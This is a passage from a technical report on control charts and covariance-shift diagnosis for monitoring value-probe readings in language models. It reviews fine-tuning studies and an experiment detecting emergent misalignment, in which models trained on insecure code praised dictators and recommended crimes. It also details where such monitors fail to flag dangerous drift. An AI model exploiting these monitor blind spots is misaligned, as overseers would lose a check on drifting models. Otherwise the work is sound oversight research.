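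For small faults in one variable, reconstruction did best, and partial contributions to SPE also beat the single-variable check. For larger faults, these three methods reached 100 percent accuracy, but complete decomposition did not. When two variables were faulty, the single-variable check did best overall. Partial decomposition was the best of the three contribution methods, which the paper attributes to multiplying by the variable's own value. Complete contributions to SPE were correct in at most 7 percent of cases. Keeping two or four components instead of the correct three generally made the contribution methods less accurate but did not affect the single-variable check.

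The advantage for single small faults also appears in an example with the three value readings. Suppose all three would have been 1.5 above their means, but honesty drops by 3, to 1.5 below its mean. Every reading is now 1.5 from its mean, so the single-variable check can't distinguish them. T² is 30, and reconstruction gives a contribution of 27.8 for honesty and 7.8 for each of the others. Contributions help here because honesty's expected value can be predicted from the two unchanged readings. When more readings move, fewer reliable ones remain to predict from.

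Fuentes-García and colleagues tested whether the single-variable check also does better under other conditions. They simulated data with 100 observations and 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, at three levels of correlation, and moved one to three variables until either statistic reached twice its limit. They scored each method by dividing the average contribution of the moved variables by that of the others. The single-variable check did better than the contribution methods in most cases. The main exception was SPE with 100 variables, where ordinary contribution plots and reconstruction did better. With ten variables, the closest match to a set of value probes, the single-variable check did best for both statistics. Data from a simulated yeast fermentation and a computer network gave similar results.

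Both studies therefore recommend detecting faults with a multivariate chart and diagnosing them one variable at a time. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues make an exception for principal components with a clear physical meaning, where they advise reporting which component changed. However, every fault in both studies displaced particular values, and neither study tested a change in correlation that leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged.

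### Reducing smearing

Some variables can contribute more than others even when nothing is wrong, so the largest contribution may come from a variable whose contribution is usually large. *funcharts*, a software package for monitoring curves (Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues, 2022), gives each variable its own limit, based on its contributions in the baseline data. This corrects for the unevenness but not for smearing, because a fault elsewhere can still push an unchanged variable over its limit. Alcala and Qin derived similar limits for reconstruction but for this reason rejected them as a way to identify the faulty variable.

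When several faults occur at once, *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring* proposes reconstructing the variables in sequence instead of judging them all from one plot. But in the value example, a sequence that starts with the largest contribution would start with fairness, which is the wrong reading.

A different approach assumes that only a few variables are faulty. It looks for a vector of displacements f that minimises

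`(x − f)'M(x − f) + λ × (sum of the absolute entries of f)`

The first term is the statistic that remains after removing the displacements, and the second is a LASSO penalty, which sets small displacements to exactly zero. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tested this by lowering variable 7 by 1.5 units in a simulation of 15 variables in four correlated blocks. Plain reconstruction identified variable 7 but also gave high contributions to the other four variables in its block. The LASSO removed most of these contributions but left variable 10's, because the penalty can't reliably choose between variables that are nearly interchangeable.

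Extra information about the variables helped. Specifying that variable 10 was normal markedly improved the result. A penalty on whole blocks marked the entire block as faulty, but adding a penalty on single variables within blocks, or using a tree of related variables, isolated variable 7. In a second test, the researchers multiplied three variables by factors between 0.5 and 0.8. The LASSO wrongly included two others, while penalizing both blocks and single variables identified only the three changed variables.

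The second test does change the covariance, but by multiplying a variable by a constant, which leaves all its correlations the same. This also lowers the variable's variance, which a separate variance chart could detect. For value readings, an operator would also have to choose the blocks, probably from baseline correlations. If the fault is a change in those correlations, the blocks may no longer be right.

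*Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (Ebrahimi, Ranjan and Paynabar, 2018) applies a related penalty to principal components to estimate which means have shifted. Its model assumes a constant covariance matrix. If only a correlation changed, the true mean shift would be zero for every reading, so a correct estimate would not identify any reading as shifted.

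### Why a changed correlation is harder to locate

A single conversation reveals little about a covariance shift, so one has to average contributions over many conversations. When the correlation between honesty and harmlessness flips from 0.8 to −0.8, complete and partial decomposition both assign each reading 4.56 of the mean T² of 9.11. Making every variance and covariance 4.56 times larger, with the correlation still at 0.8, would produce exactly the same two bars.

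The table compares the two changes. Its last row uses the contributions that Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also assign to pairs of readings. The contribution of readings j and k is 2x_j x_k ω_jk, where ω_jk is the (j, k) entry of the inverse covariance matrix.

| Average per conversation | Baseline | Correlation flips to −0.8 | Covariance matrix grows 4.56-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of each reading | 1 | 1 | 4.56 |
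| Complete or partial contribution of each reading | 1 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Reconstruction-based contribution of each reading | 1 | 8.11 | 4.56 |
| Contribution of the pair | −3.56 | 3.56 | −16.2 |

The single-variable check that worked best for displaced values is useless for the flip, as the first row shows. Reconstruction-based contributions rise more after the flip than after the growth in variance, but a plot of them still shows two equal bars. The sign of the pair contribution distinguishes the two changes. In the single conversation with readings of 2 and −2, the pair contribution accounts for 17.8 of the 20 points each reading receives.

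If the correlation between two readings changes, the change can't be attributed to either one, because a correlation is a property of the pair. A third reading can make it possible to single one out. Suppose honesty stops correlating with harmlessness and fairness, which remain correlated with each other at 0.8. The average reconstruction-based contribution is then 5.9 for honesty and 2.4 for each of the others, and the partial contributions are 3.5 and 2.2. If only the correlation between honesty and harmlessness weakens, from 0.8 to 0.5, the reconstruction-based averages are 1.9 each for honesty and harmlessness and 0.6 for fairness, which correctly suggests a change in that pair.

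When the means are unchanged, partial decomposition gives reading i an average contribution equal to the sum, over all k, of ω_ik times the new covariance of readings i and k. This average therefore depends only on reading i's own variance and covariances. In the last example, the partial averages are 1.46 for both honesty and harmlessness, and exactly 1 for fairness, whose relationships haven't changed. Smearing across readings in individual conversations cancels out in the average.

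The averages are much less helpful with more readings. In the earlier example of ten readings, where one pair's correlation falls from 0.5 to zero, the average contribution of the two readings rises from 1 to only 1.09 with partial decomposition and 1.18 with reconstruction. An operator would need about 3,100 conversations with partial decomposition, or about 540 with reconstruction, for the rise to equal three standard errors. The covariance between the two readings differs from its baseline by three standard errors after only 45 conversations. A stricter limit of four standard errors, to allow for testing all 45 pairs, requires about 80.

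A new correlation between readings that were unrelated at baseline may not appear in any of these plots. If ω_jk is zero, the pair contribution is always zero, and the average partial and reconstruction-based contributions do not change. So an operator worried that two values are merging into one has to examine the covariances directly.

### Testing the relationships themselves

The simplest way to look for a changed relationship is to use regression-adjusted variables. To compute them, an operator predicts each reading from the others with the baseline regression and divides the error by its baseline standard deviation. The VMIX chart does this for one of its two readings. The squared value equals the reconstruction-based contribution to T², but the unsquared errors also keep their sign. Regressing them on the other readings shows which predictor's relationship to the reading has changed.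 In the flip, the regression slope between the two readings changes from 0.8 to −0.8.

Several methods test the covariance entries as a group. Ebadi and colleagues describe a step-down procedure by Sullivan and colleagues (2007), which compares estimates of every mean, standard deviation and correlation before and after the suspected change. It looks for the largest set of parameters with no significant evidence of change and reports the rest as changed. For the flip, it would ideally report only the correlation. Ten readings have 65 such parameters and therefore more than 10¹⁹ possible sets, too many to search exhaustively. In simulations with two normally distributed variables, Mingoti and Pinto found that this approach usually detected changes better than VMAX and VMIX, but those results don't show how often it named the right parameter.

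Zou and colleagues (2011) treat diagnosis as model selection. Each candidate model allows certain means and covariances to change and keeps the others fixed. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores how well each model fits, with a penalty of ln n for each changed parameter, where n is the number of observations. An adaptive LASSO produces a short list of candidates, so the method doesn't have to score every combination. The method returns a set of changed parameters, which can include individual covariances. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that it assumes the operator knows when the change happened.

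Wang and colleagues (2020) instead use Bayesian variable selection, sampling many possible sets of changed covariance entries in proportion to each set's probability given the data. Their method covers only covariance shifts. According to Ebadi and colleagues, it did better overall than Zou's in simulations, especially when correlations shifted. This is the most relevant comparison for value readings, although it comes from the paper that introduced Wang's method.

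Other methods identify variables instead of relationships. Mason and colleagues (2010) decompose Wilks' ratio to find which variables contributed to an alarm. For single observations, the decomposition can't reveal a change that T² misses. Cheng and Cheng (2008) trained neural networks and support vector machines to recognise which variable caused a shift in the covariance matrix. Such classifiers need labelled examples of every kind of shift, which an operator would have to simulate.

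Fan and colleagues (2020) subtract the covariance matrix after a possible change from the one before it. They then search for the weighted combination of readings whose variance differs most between the two periods, allowing only a few nonzero weights. In the example of ten readings, the difference matrix has only two nonzero entries, both for the pair that lost its correlation. Apart from sampling error, the best combination is the sum or the difference of those two readings, with zero weight on the other eight. This result is easy to interpret because it identifies the pair and shows whether the two readings now move together more or less than before. The method also doesn't whiten the data, which would spread the change across other entries. Fan and colleagues designed it to detect changes within baseline data, and Ebadi and colleagues report that it performs well for weak, sparse shifts.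 As with Sullivan's procedure, this evidence is about detecting a change, not about identifying which relationship changed.

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem under the name feature shift. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) consider an attacker who takes over one sensor and replays its readings from an earlier day. The sensor's own distribution looks normal, but its readings no longer match those of nearby sensors. The paper's test checks whether each variable's distribution given all the others has changed between two datasets. Estimating these conditional distributions from the nearest data points was slow and relatively inaccurate. A model of the joint density worked better, and the paper proposes comparing the gradients of its logarithm between the datasets, which gives a statistic for every variable at once.

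The test is well suited to joint shifts and, unlike most covariance charts, can detect nonlinear relationships. But it is still subject to a form of smearing. When honesty stops correlating with harmlessness and fairness, it also stops helping to predict them, so all three conditional distributions change. With normal distributions, the gradient statistic is 3.6 times as large for honesty as for each of the others, so honesty ranks first, but with enough data the test would flag the other two as well.

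*Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) trains a classifier to tell baseline data from new data, then identifies the shifted variables by how important each one is to the classifier. It repeats this over several rounds. The result is again a list of variables, so an operator would still have to work out which relationships among them had changed.

With ten readings and a known date for the model update, I-shaped searches and elaborate penalties add little to a table of the 45 correlations before and after the update. Sparse methods become more attractive with 66 readings, which have 2,145 pairs. In either case, the amount of data after the change limits how well a changed correlation can be detected. With 50 independent conversations, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so a change from 0 to 0.3 is only about two standard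 errors. Ebadi and colleagues list identifying the responsible variables and separating mean shifts from covariance shifts among the problems that need more research.

### From a changed pair to its cause

Even a correct diagnosis identifies only a change among the probe outputs. The covariance matrix of 4,096 activation coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 55 for ten probe outputs. Very different changes in the activations can therefore produce the same change in the outputs.

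Van den Kerkhof and colleagues likewise note that identifying the affected sensors in a factory narrows the search, but an engineer still has to find the fault, because principal components describe correlation, not causation. The engineer can often trace a sensor to a particular valve or pump, whereas an honesty probe has no such physical location and reads a layer whose activations depend on all the earlier layers. Some run-time detectors compute a score for each layer, which shows where a deviation becomes visible but not necessarily where it began.

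To find the cause, an operator has to change something and see whether the old relationship returns. If tests on a fixed panel of prompts show that the weights are responsible, the operator could restore the old weights in one group of layers at a time and measure the correlation again. Tracing the change to training data would require retraining without the suspected examples, which would take far more computation. Identifying which relationship between the readings changed makes these experiments easier to design, because the operator then knows which correlation to measure after each one.

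## Experiments on how value readings move together

A control chart for value readings relies on the correlations between them staying stable while the model is unchanged. Hardly any experiments have tested this directly. Most measured either the angles between value directions or how training on one value changes a model's behaviour on others. Neither measurement can serve as a baseline, because the covariance of two readings depends on the covariance of the activations as well as on the two directions. Both help predict which relationships an update might disturb.

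### How models arrange value directions

Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of angles between value directions. They took 66 values, such as admitting uncertainty and respecting a user's choices, from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. For each combination of four open models and two training methods, they computed the cosine between every pair of value directions, which gave eight 66-by-66 matrices. The rank correlation between pairs of matrices averaged 0.84.

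Both matrices for a model seem to describe it before any training on values, but the models meant for preference tuning had already received general instruction training. Liu and colleagues had removed every example relevant to the 66 values from that training. For the two smaller models, the matrices with and without this neutral training agreed at 0.82 and 0.83. These two models come from different families, and their matrices agreed at 0.86 and 0.90 when both had the same preparation. Neutral instruction training was therefore associated with a larger rearrangement of the value directions than a change of model family. Part of the difference may come from the example responses, which each model generated itself.

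This agreement isn't close enough to justify using one model's control limits for another. A rank correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30 percent of the variation in the ranks unexplained, and the correlation would stay the same if every cosine in one model rose by 0.2.

In Schwartz's theory, the ten values form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) recovered roughly this circle from ten directions, whose first two principal components explained 72.5 percent of the variance. But *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that some opposing values, including security and self-direction, have similar directions. An operator can't tell from either result whether readings for security and self-direction rise and fall together across conversations.

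A reported correlation between trait vectors may not measure how their readings move together across inputs. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) correlated trait vectors across the 3,584 coordinates of the activations instead. In practice, these correlations measure the angles between the vectors, since replacing them with cosines left the paper's main statistic, an agreement of 0.76 with a matching matrix for humans, unchanged to four decimal places.

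Correlations can also be measured between the values in a model's output. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these also form a circle, with social responsibility close to rule-following and opposite risk-taking. Each model's relative preferences were fairly consistent between sets of prompts, with an average correlation of 0.87. This is evidence of stable behaviour, but probe readings may be more or less stable.

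### How training on one value moves the others

Liu and colleagues also trained copies of the four models on one value at a time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 5,000 example responses for each of the 66 values. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, used 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. Another language model then scored the copies in about 11,000 scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions.

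Training closed, on average, between 26 and 42 percent of the gap between a model's earlier score on the target value and a perfect score. It also changed other values. For Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average change was 33 percent for the target value and 18 percent, up or down, for the others. In the worst case, one value's score fell by 79 percent. The similarity of the values' written descriptions predicted these side effects with a rank correlation of only 0.05, compared with the 0.45 mentioned earlier for activation directions. An operator who used the values' names to choose which pairs of readings to monitor would therefore do little better than chance.

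The side effects also depended on the training method. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations between the matrices.

| Comparison | Cosines between value directions | Effects of training on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, different models | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Different training methods | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.58 to 0.69 |

An operator who has seen which values tend to move together over several rounds of preference tuning can't assume that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) will move them in the same way. Hunter and colleagues found something similar for behavioural traits. The effects of SFT on other models predicted its effects on a given model at 0.71, but the effects of reinforcement learning on that same model, with a judge's score as the reward, predicted them at only 0.42.

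Covariance is symmetric, but the effect of training one trait on another need not be. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standardised units, while training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Across all pairs of traits, the effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other at 0.18 for SFT and 0.56 for reinforcement learning.

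The ceiling of 0.89 in Liu and colleagues' study implies a figure near the higher of these. The ceiling is the average correlation between a matrix of effects and a symmetric version of itself. If the symmetric version averages the effects in the two directions, and s is the correlation between them, the ceiling should be about √((1 + s)/2), which gives s = 0.58. Even an accurate covariance matrix, being symmetric, would therefore be an incomplete guide to the side effects of training.

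Hunter and colleagues analysed a real covariance structure, but of behaviour scores rather than readings. They treated each altered version of a model as one observation, with 73 to 89 versions per model, some changed by training and others only by prompts. Factor analysis, which explains many correlations with a few hidden variables, reduced 19 traits to three factors, one of which groups power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy. All three factors recurred in each of the three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is encouraging for a chart that plots one point per model version, but it is weak evidence about single conversations. The factors also partly reflect which traits the researchers chose to elicit.

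These groupings mostly did not appear in the activations, where even opposite behaviours did not correspond to opposite changes. In the activation experiment described earlier, which used a different model and set of traits, only one of six behavioural factors matched an axis of activation change more closely than expected by chance. The main pattern was a single drift axis shared by all 24 fine-tuned copies, which accounted for 52 percent of the length of the average activation change. Two changes with nothing else in common would therefore have a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27. The actual cosines ranged from 0.09 to 0.84.

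A shared drift in the average activation is a mean shift, and it can't be used to infer covariance within a set of prompts. Treating this drift as normal variation would prevent many false alarms, but the chart would also tend to miss any undesirable drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the typical side effects of SFT included refusing fewer harmful requests and caring less about the user.

### When values move during training

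Evidence on when values shift helps an operator decide when to repeat Phase I. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stated positions through training. They asked successive checkpoints 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, generated five answers to each question, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed these positions quickly. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. On Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. A monitor that examined only a few widely spaced checkpoints could miss most of the change.

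Preference training on standard datasets usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, although one method raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected responses in the data often taking similar positions. When they created pairs with opposite positions, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support on immigration, while PPO, a method that penalises departures from the earlier model, produced almost none. These experiments measured behaviour one topic at a time, so they can't show whether any correlations changed.

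*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found similar timing when it trained a probe for whether a model recognises a test at several stages of Olmo's training. The probe's direction after SFT had a cosine of only 0.72 with the base model's direction for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. It hardly moved after that, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later stages. This is only one direction, for a concept that isn't a value, but together with the results on stated positions it is reason to set at least a new baseline after SFT.

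The position of the reading also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training left information about a text's authorship largely unchanged at the text's tokens but reorganised it at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even new probes trained after post-training were less accurate at that position on at least one set of texts. If values behave the same way, readings from the start of an answer will need a new baseline more often than readings from the text itself.

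### How accurately probes measure values

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each of their ten probes responds more strongly to its own value than to the others. They trained the probes on short discussions of abstract values such as courage and equality, then applied them to new discussions, stories about events and reasoning about decisions. In all six models and for all three kinds of text, the probes gave higher average scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values. For the stories, the scores also agreed with ratings by three leading language models.

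This test compares average readings, so a probe can pass it even if its readings are strongly correlated with those of other probes. Suppose each reading is the sum of a shared component, which rises when a text discusses any value, and a component specific to that probe's value. If the shared component has a variance of 4 in ordinary traffic, each specific component has a variance of 1, and all the components are independent, any two readings have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. The courage probe can still score highest on texts about courage. These probes also replace negative token scores with zero, so readings on unrelated texts probably cluster near zero, and control limits based on the normal distribution would fit them poorly.

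Liscio and colleagues tested their probe for the ten Schwartz values on labelled texts. In three models, it reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 and a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.66. They consider this a reasonable basis for their experiments because value labels are subjective. However, the labelled texts were not part of conversations, and the researchers did not check the probe's readings on conversations against human judgements.

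They then tracked the difference between two standardised readings over ten turns, much like the chart of honesty minus harmlessness. In Qwen3-14B, with no instructions to favour either value, universalism minus power rose by 0.97 between the first and last turns, and self-direction minus security fell by 0.87. These are changes in average readings, not in covariance, and the difference alone doesn't show which reading moved. But the changes are large enough that a baseline from first turns would not suit tenth turns.

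### How probe error weakens a correlation

Inaccurate probes make related values look less related. Write each standardised reading as x = rt + e, where t is the standardised strength of the value, r is the correlation between the reading and the value, and e is the probe's error. If the errors are unrelated to the values and to each other, they drop out of the covariance, and

`Corr(x₁, x₂) = r₁r₂ × Corr(t₁, t₂)`

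If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, r = 0.65 for both probes gives r₁r₂ = 0.42, so a true correlation of 0.8 between honesty and harmlessness would appear as 0.34. The table shows how this changes the earlier two-reading example, with the T² control limit still set for one false alarm in 370 points.

| True correlation after the change | Correlation of the readings | T² run length, perfect probes | T² run length, r = 0.65 | Alt's expression, perfect probes | Alt's expression, r = 0.65 |
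|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no change) | 0.34 | 370 | 370 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 130 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| −0.8 | −0.34 | 4 | 55 | 7.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 900 | 415 | 0.64 | 0.006 |

The T² chart loses most of its advantage over separate charts. Alt's chart can still detect a lost correlation, but with 100 conversations per batch its statistic would average about 17, barely above the limit of 14.2. If the two values nearly merge, with their correlation rising to 0.95, a batch would need about 1,900 conversations for the average to reach the limit, whereas 100 would be plenty with perfect probes.

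These figures may be too pessimistic, because label errors also lower a probe's measured accuracy. If the labels correlate with the true values at 0.85, the probe's correlation with the true values is 0.65/0.85 = 0.76, and the readings would correlate at 0.47 instead of 0.34. Averaging over turns would also raise the correlation, to 0.60 even with r = 0.65, if the values stay constant over four turns and the errors are independent across turns.

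Errors that two probes share are a bigger problem. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they add (1 − 0.65²) × 0.5 = 0.29 to the correlation of the readings, so two unrelated values would appear related. Such errors are plausible because Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, report that some models conflate different kinds of good. Moral value influenced these models' judgements of grammatical and economic value more than it does in human norms, and removing the activation vectors associated with morality corrected this. Two value probes could similarly pick up the same general sense of "good". A change in that component would change the covariance of the readings even if the relationship between the two values stayed the same.

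### The missing before-and-after comparison

No published study seems to have compared the full covariance matrix of value readings before and after training. Martorell and Bianchi correlated readings from different probes, but the probes measured affective states and the models' weights did not change. Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven trait readings through fine-tuning but first averaged each one over the prompts.

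*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning, one concept at a time. It measured the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples of a concept, then divided the distance after fine-tuning by the distance before. For all seven concepts tested, changes in this ratio correlated significantly with changes in behaviour. This supports using single readings, but also suggests that fine-tuning changes their spread, which would require new control limits.

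The closest experiment is *HARC* (2026), which fine-tuned models to couple the direction for recognising harm with the direction for refusing. The cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers and in the layers after them. In a Llama model, prompts designed to get around safety training activated at most one of the directions before fine-tuning and both afterwards. A covariance chart should be able to detect a change like this, but *HARC* reports cosines and clusters of prompts instead of covariance matrices. A stronger correlation isn't always a bad sign, since here it was meant to make the model harder to attack.

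Much of the material for a direct test already exists. Liu and colleagues' experiments produced about 460 copies of four models, with each copy trained on a single value, and directions for all 66 values. The test would involve running the same prompts through a model before and after training and keeping the reading vector for each prompt. The earlier estimate suggests that 550 varied prompts would be enough for ten of the values, and about 22,000 for all 66. Hunter and colleagues' neutral fine-tuning runs, three for each model, would show how much the covariance matrix changes when training isn't meant to change the model's values.

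## An experiment that tracked seven trait readings through fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from seven trait readings and tested whether it could detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that some models develop after training on a narrow task. The experiment is the best evidence so far on whether several readings give more information about a changing model than one does, although the monitor isn't a control chart.

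### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, researchers fine-tune a model on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevents this.

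Other training data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training OpenAI models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers.

How often this misalignment occurs depends on the questions and the model. Nadaf notes that the researchers who discovered it found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the model had on average acquired 93 percent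 of the coding skill by its last safe checkpoint.

Superficial features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 safe examples seemed to realign a misaligned model and protect it against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the answers were similar in length, the researchers could misalign the model again.

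### From seven readings to a predicted misalignment rate

Nghiem and colleagues used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Before fine-tuning each model, they computed its directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then kept these directions fixed.

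Every ten training steps, the researchers measured the seven average trait readings on their 115 prompts. The prompts cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, and some press the model to agree with the user, but none mentions the seven traits. They subtracted each reading's pre-fine-tuning value, then divided by the length of the original average activation so that models with very different activation sizes could be compared. The seven resulting numbers at each checkpoint are called the drift vector.

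Most of the fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each model was fine-tuned three times on each dataset. Four datasets were used to calibrate the monitor: insecure code, a mixture containing some harmful requests with compliant answers, bad medical advice, and ordinary mathematics problems. Three more were used to test the finished monitor: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Fine-tuning on the number sequences turned out to be harmless in these models.

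To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6 percent of its usable answers were misaligned. With 72 answers, the standard error at that rate is about 2.8 percentage points, so labels close to the threshold are unreliable.

For each model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the misalignment rate from the drift vector. The monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6 percent.

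### One main axis of drift

In a principal component analysis of the final drift vectors from the 48 calibration runs, one axis accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance. An even spread over seven axes would give each about 14 percent. Calibration runs moved along this axis towards lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, and removing any one dataset hardly changed its direction. Hunter and colleagues found a similar shared fine-tuning axis.

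The main axis dominates partly because the directions overlap. The directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility mostly point the same way and away from the other three, so even a random change in the activations moves several readings together. When the researchers replaced the real changes with random ones of the same size, the main axis accounted for more than 54.5 percent of the variance in only 5 percent of simulations.

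They also whitened the readings to remove the overlap. The whitening used the angles between the directions, whereas a control chart would use the baseline covariance. Within each model, the main axis still held 67 to 98 percent of the variance. For all four models together, its share fell from 78.6 to 56.9 percent, so the models have less of a common direction than appeared before whitening.

A control chart shouldn't use the covariance of these 48 runs as its baseline, because many of them ended in misalignment. T² would then divide drift along the main axis by a large variance, making it least sensitive in the direction dangerous runs tend to move.

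### Detection on new datasets

The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, and 217 of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8 percent) and raised five false alarms at the 251 safe ones (2.0 percent). The table compares the monitor with other measurements that the researchers analyzed with the same kind of regression.

| Measurement | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
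|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait readings | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven trait readings | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Main drift axis | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | Linear | 17.1% | 10.8% |
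| Seven principal components of the activation change | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven components fitted to misalignment rates | Linear | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the activation change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 features from a sparse autoencoder | Linear | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | Random forest | 50.2% | 16.7% |

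A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers also tried seven readings unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality, and sets of seven random directions. A random forest missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints with the unrelated readings and 43.9 percent with the random directions, so the choice of traits matters.

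The persona vector is the strongest single-direction alternative. With linear regression, it flagged almost as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven readings did with a random forest, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The comparison slightly favours the seven readings, because the persona reading was averaged over 20 prompts instead of 115.

The advantage of seven readings also depends on the regression method. With linear regression, they did little better than the main axis alone, which missed 19.4 percent and had the same false-alarm rate. In cross-validation on the calibration data, with each dataset serving in turn as the test, all three methods had a balanced accuracy of 70.5 to 71.7 percent, which gave little reason to prefer the random forest. An operator could have chosen gradient boosting and had almost six times as many false alarms as with the random forest.

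The monitor gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6 percent. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in four it did so afterwards. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The monitor's practical benefit is its lower cost, because it only has to process 115 prompts, whereas the behavioural test has to generate answers and pay for another model to judge them.

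### Two LLaMA runs with the same main-axis drift

Two LLaMA runs ended at about the same point on the main axis but had different seven-number profiles and very different misalignment rates. Both ended about 0.49 along the axis, in units of the original average activation's length. The misalignment rate was 4.0 percent for the run on insecure code and 29.2 percent for the run on subtly wrong advice, a gap far too large to be sampling error.

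If a chart retained only this first principal component, both runs would have the same T², and only the squared prediction error (SPE) could distinguish them. LLaMA accounted for 35 of the 41 dangerous checkpoints that the main-axis monitor missed. In the other three models, monitoring that axis alone was nearly enough to detect the dangerous checkpoints.

The pair isn't evidence of a joint shift, because nobody checked whether each reading stayed within its own band. A different single reading might have been enough. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to choose, honesty was the last one left. A monitor that used honesty alone missed six dangerous checkpoints (2.76 percent) instead of four. One that used honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made all the same decisions as the full set.

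The choice of readings mattered more than their number. Monitoring only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from LLaMA, even though harmlessness and helpfulness have the largest weights on the main axis. A contribution plot would probably draw an operator's attention to those two readings because they moved most. The most useful readings also varied between models, with a median rank correlation of only 0.04 between the trait rankings for different models.

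### Benign drift and recalibration

All 12 safe runs in the main test used the number sequences, which barely changed the models, so the researchers added a harder control. They took a dataset of reckless stories about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt, and fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions.

Misalignment reached 7.4 to 26.4 percent after fine-tuning on the reckless stories and at most 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on the safe ones. In LLaMA, the safe stories caused 72 percent as much drift as the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21 percent as high. Across 312 checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9 percent of the safe ones. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to more than the amount of fine-tuning. Given Rao and colleagues' result, a repeat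 should also match the two sets of stories in length.

The monitor was much less reliable when other conditions changed. The table gives its results without recalibration.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded trait prompts, same alarm threshold | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
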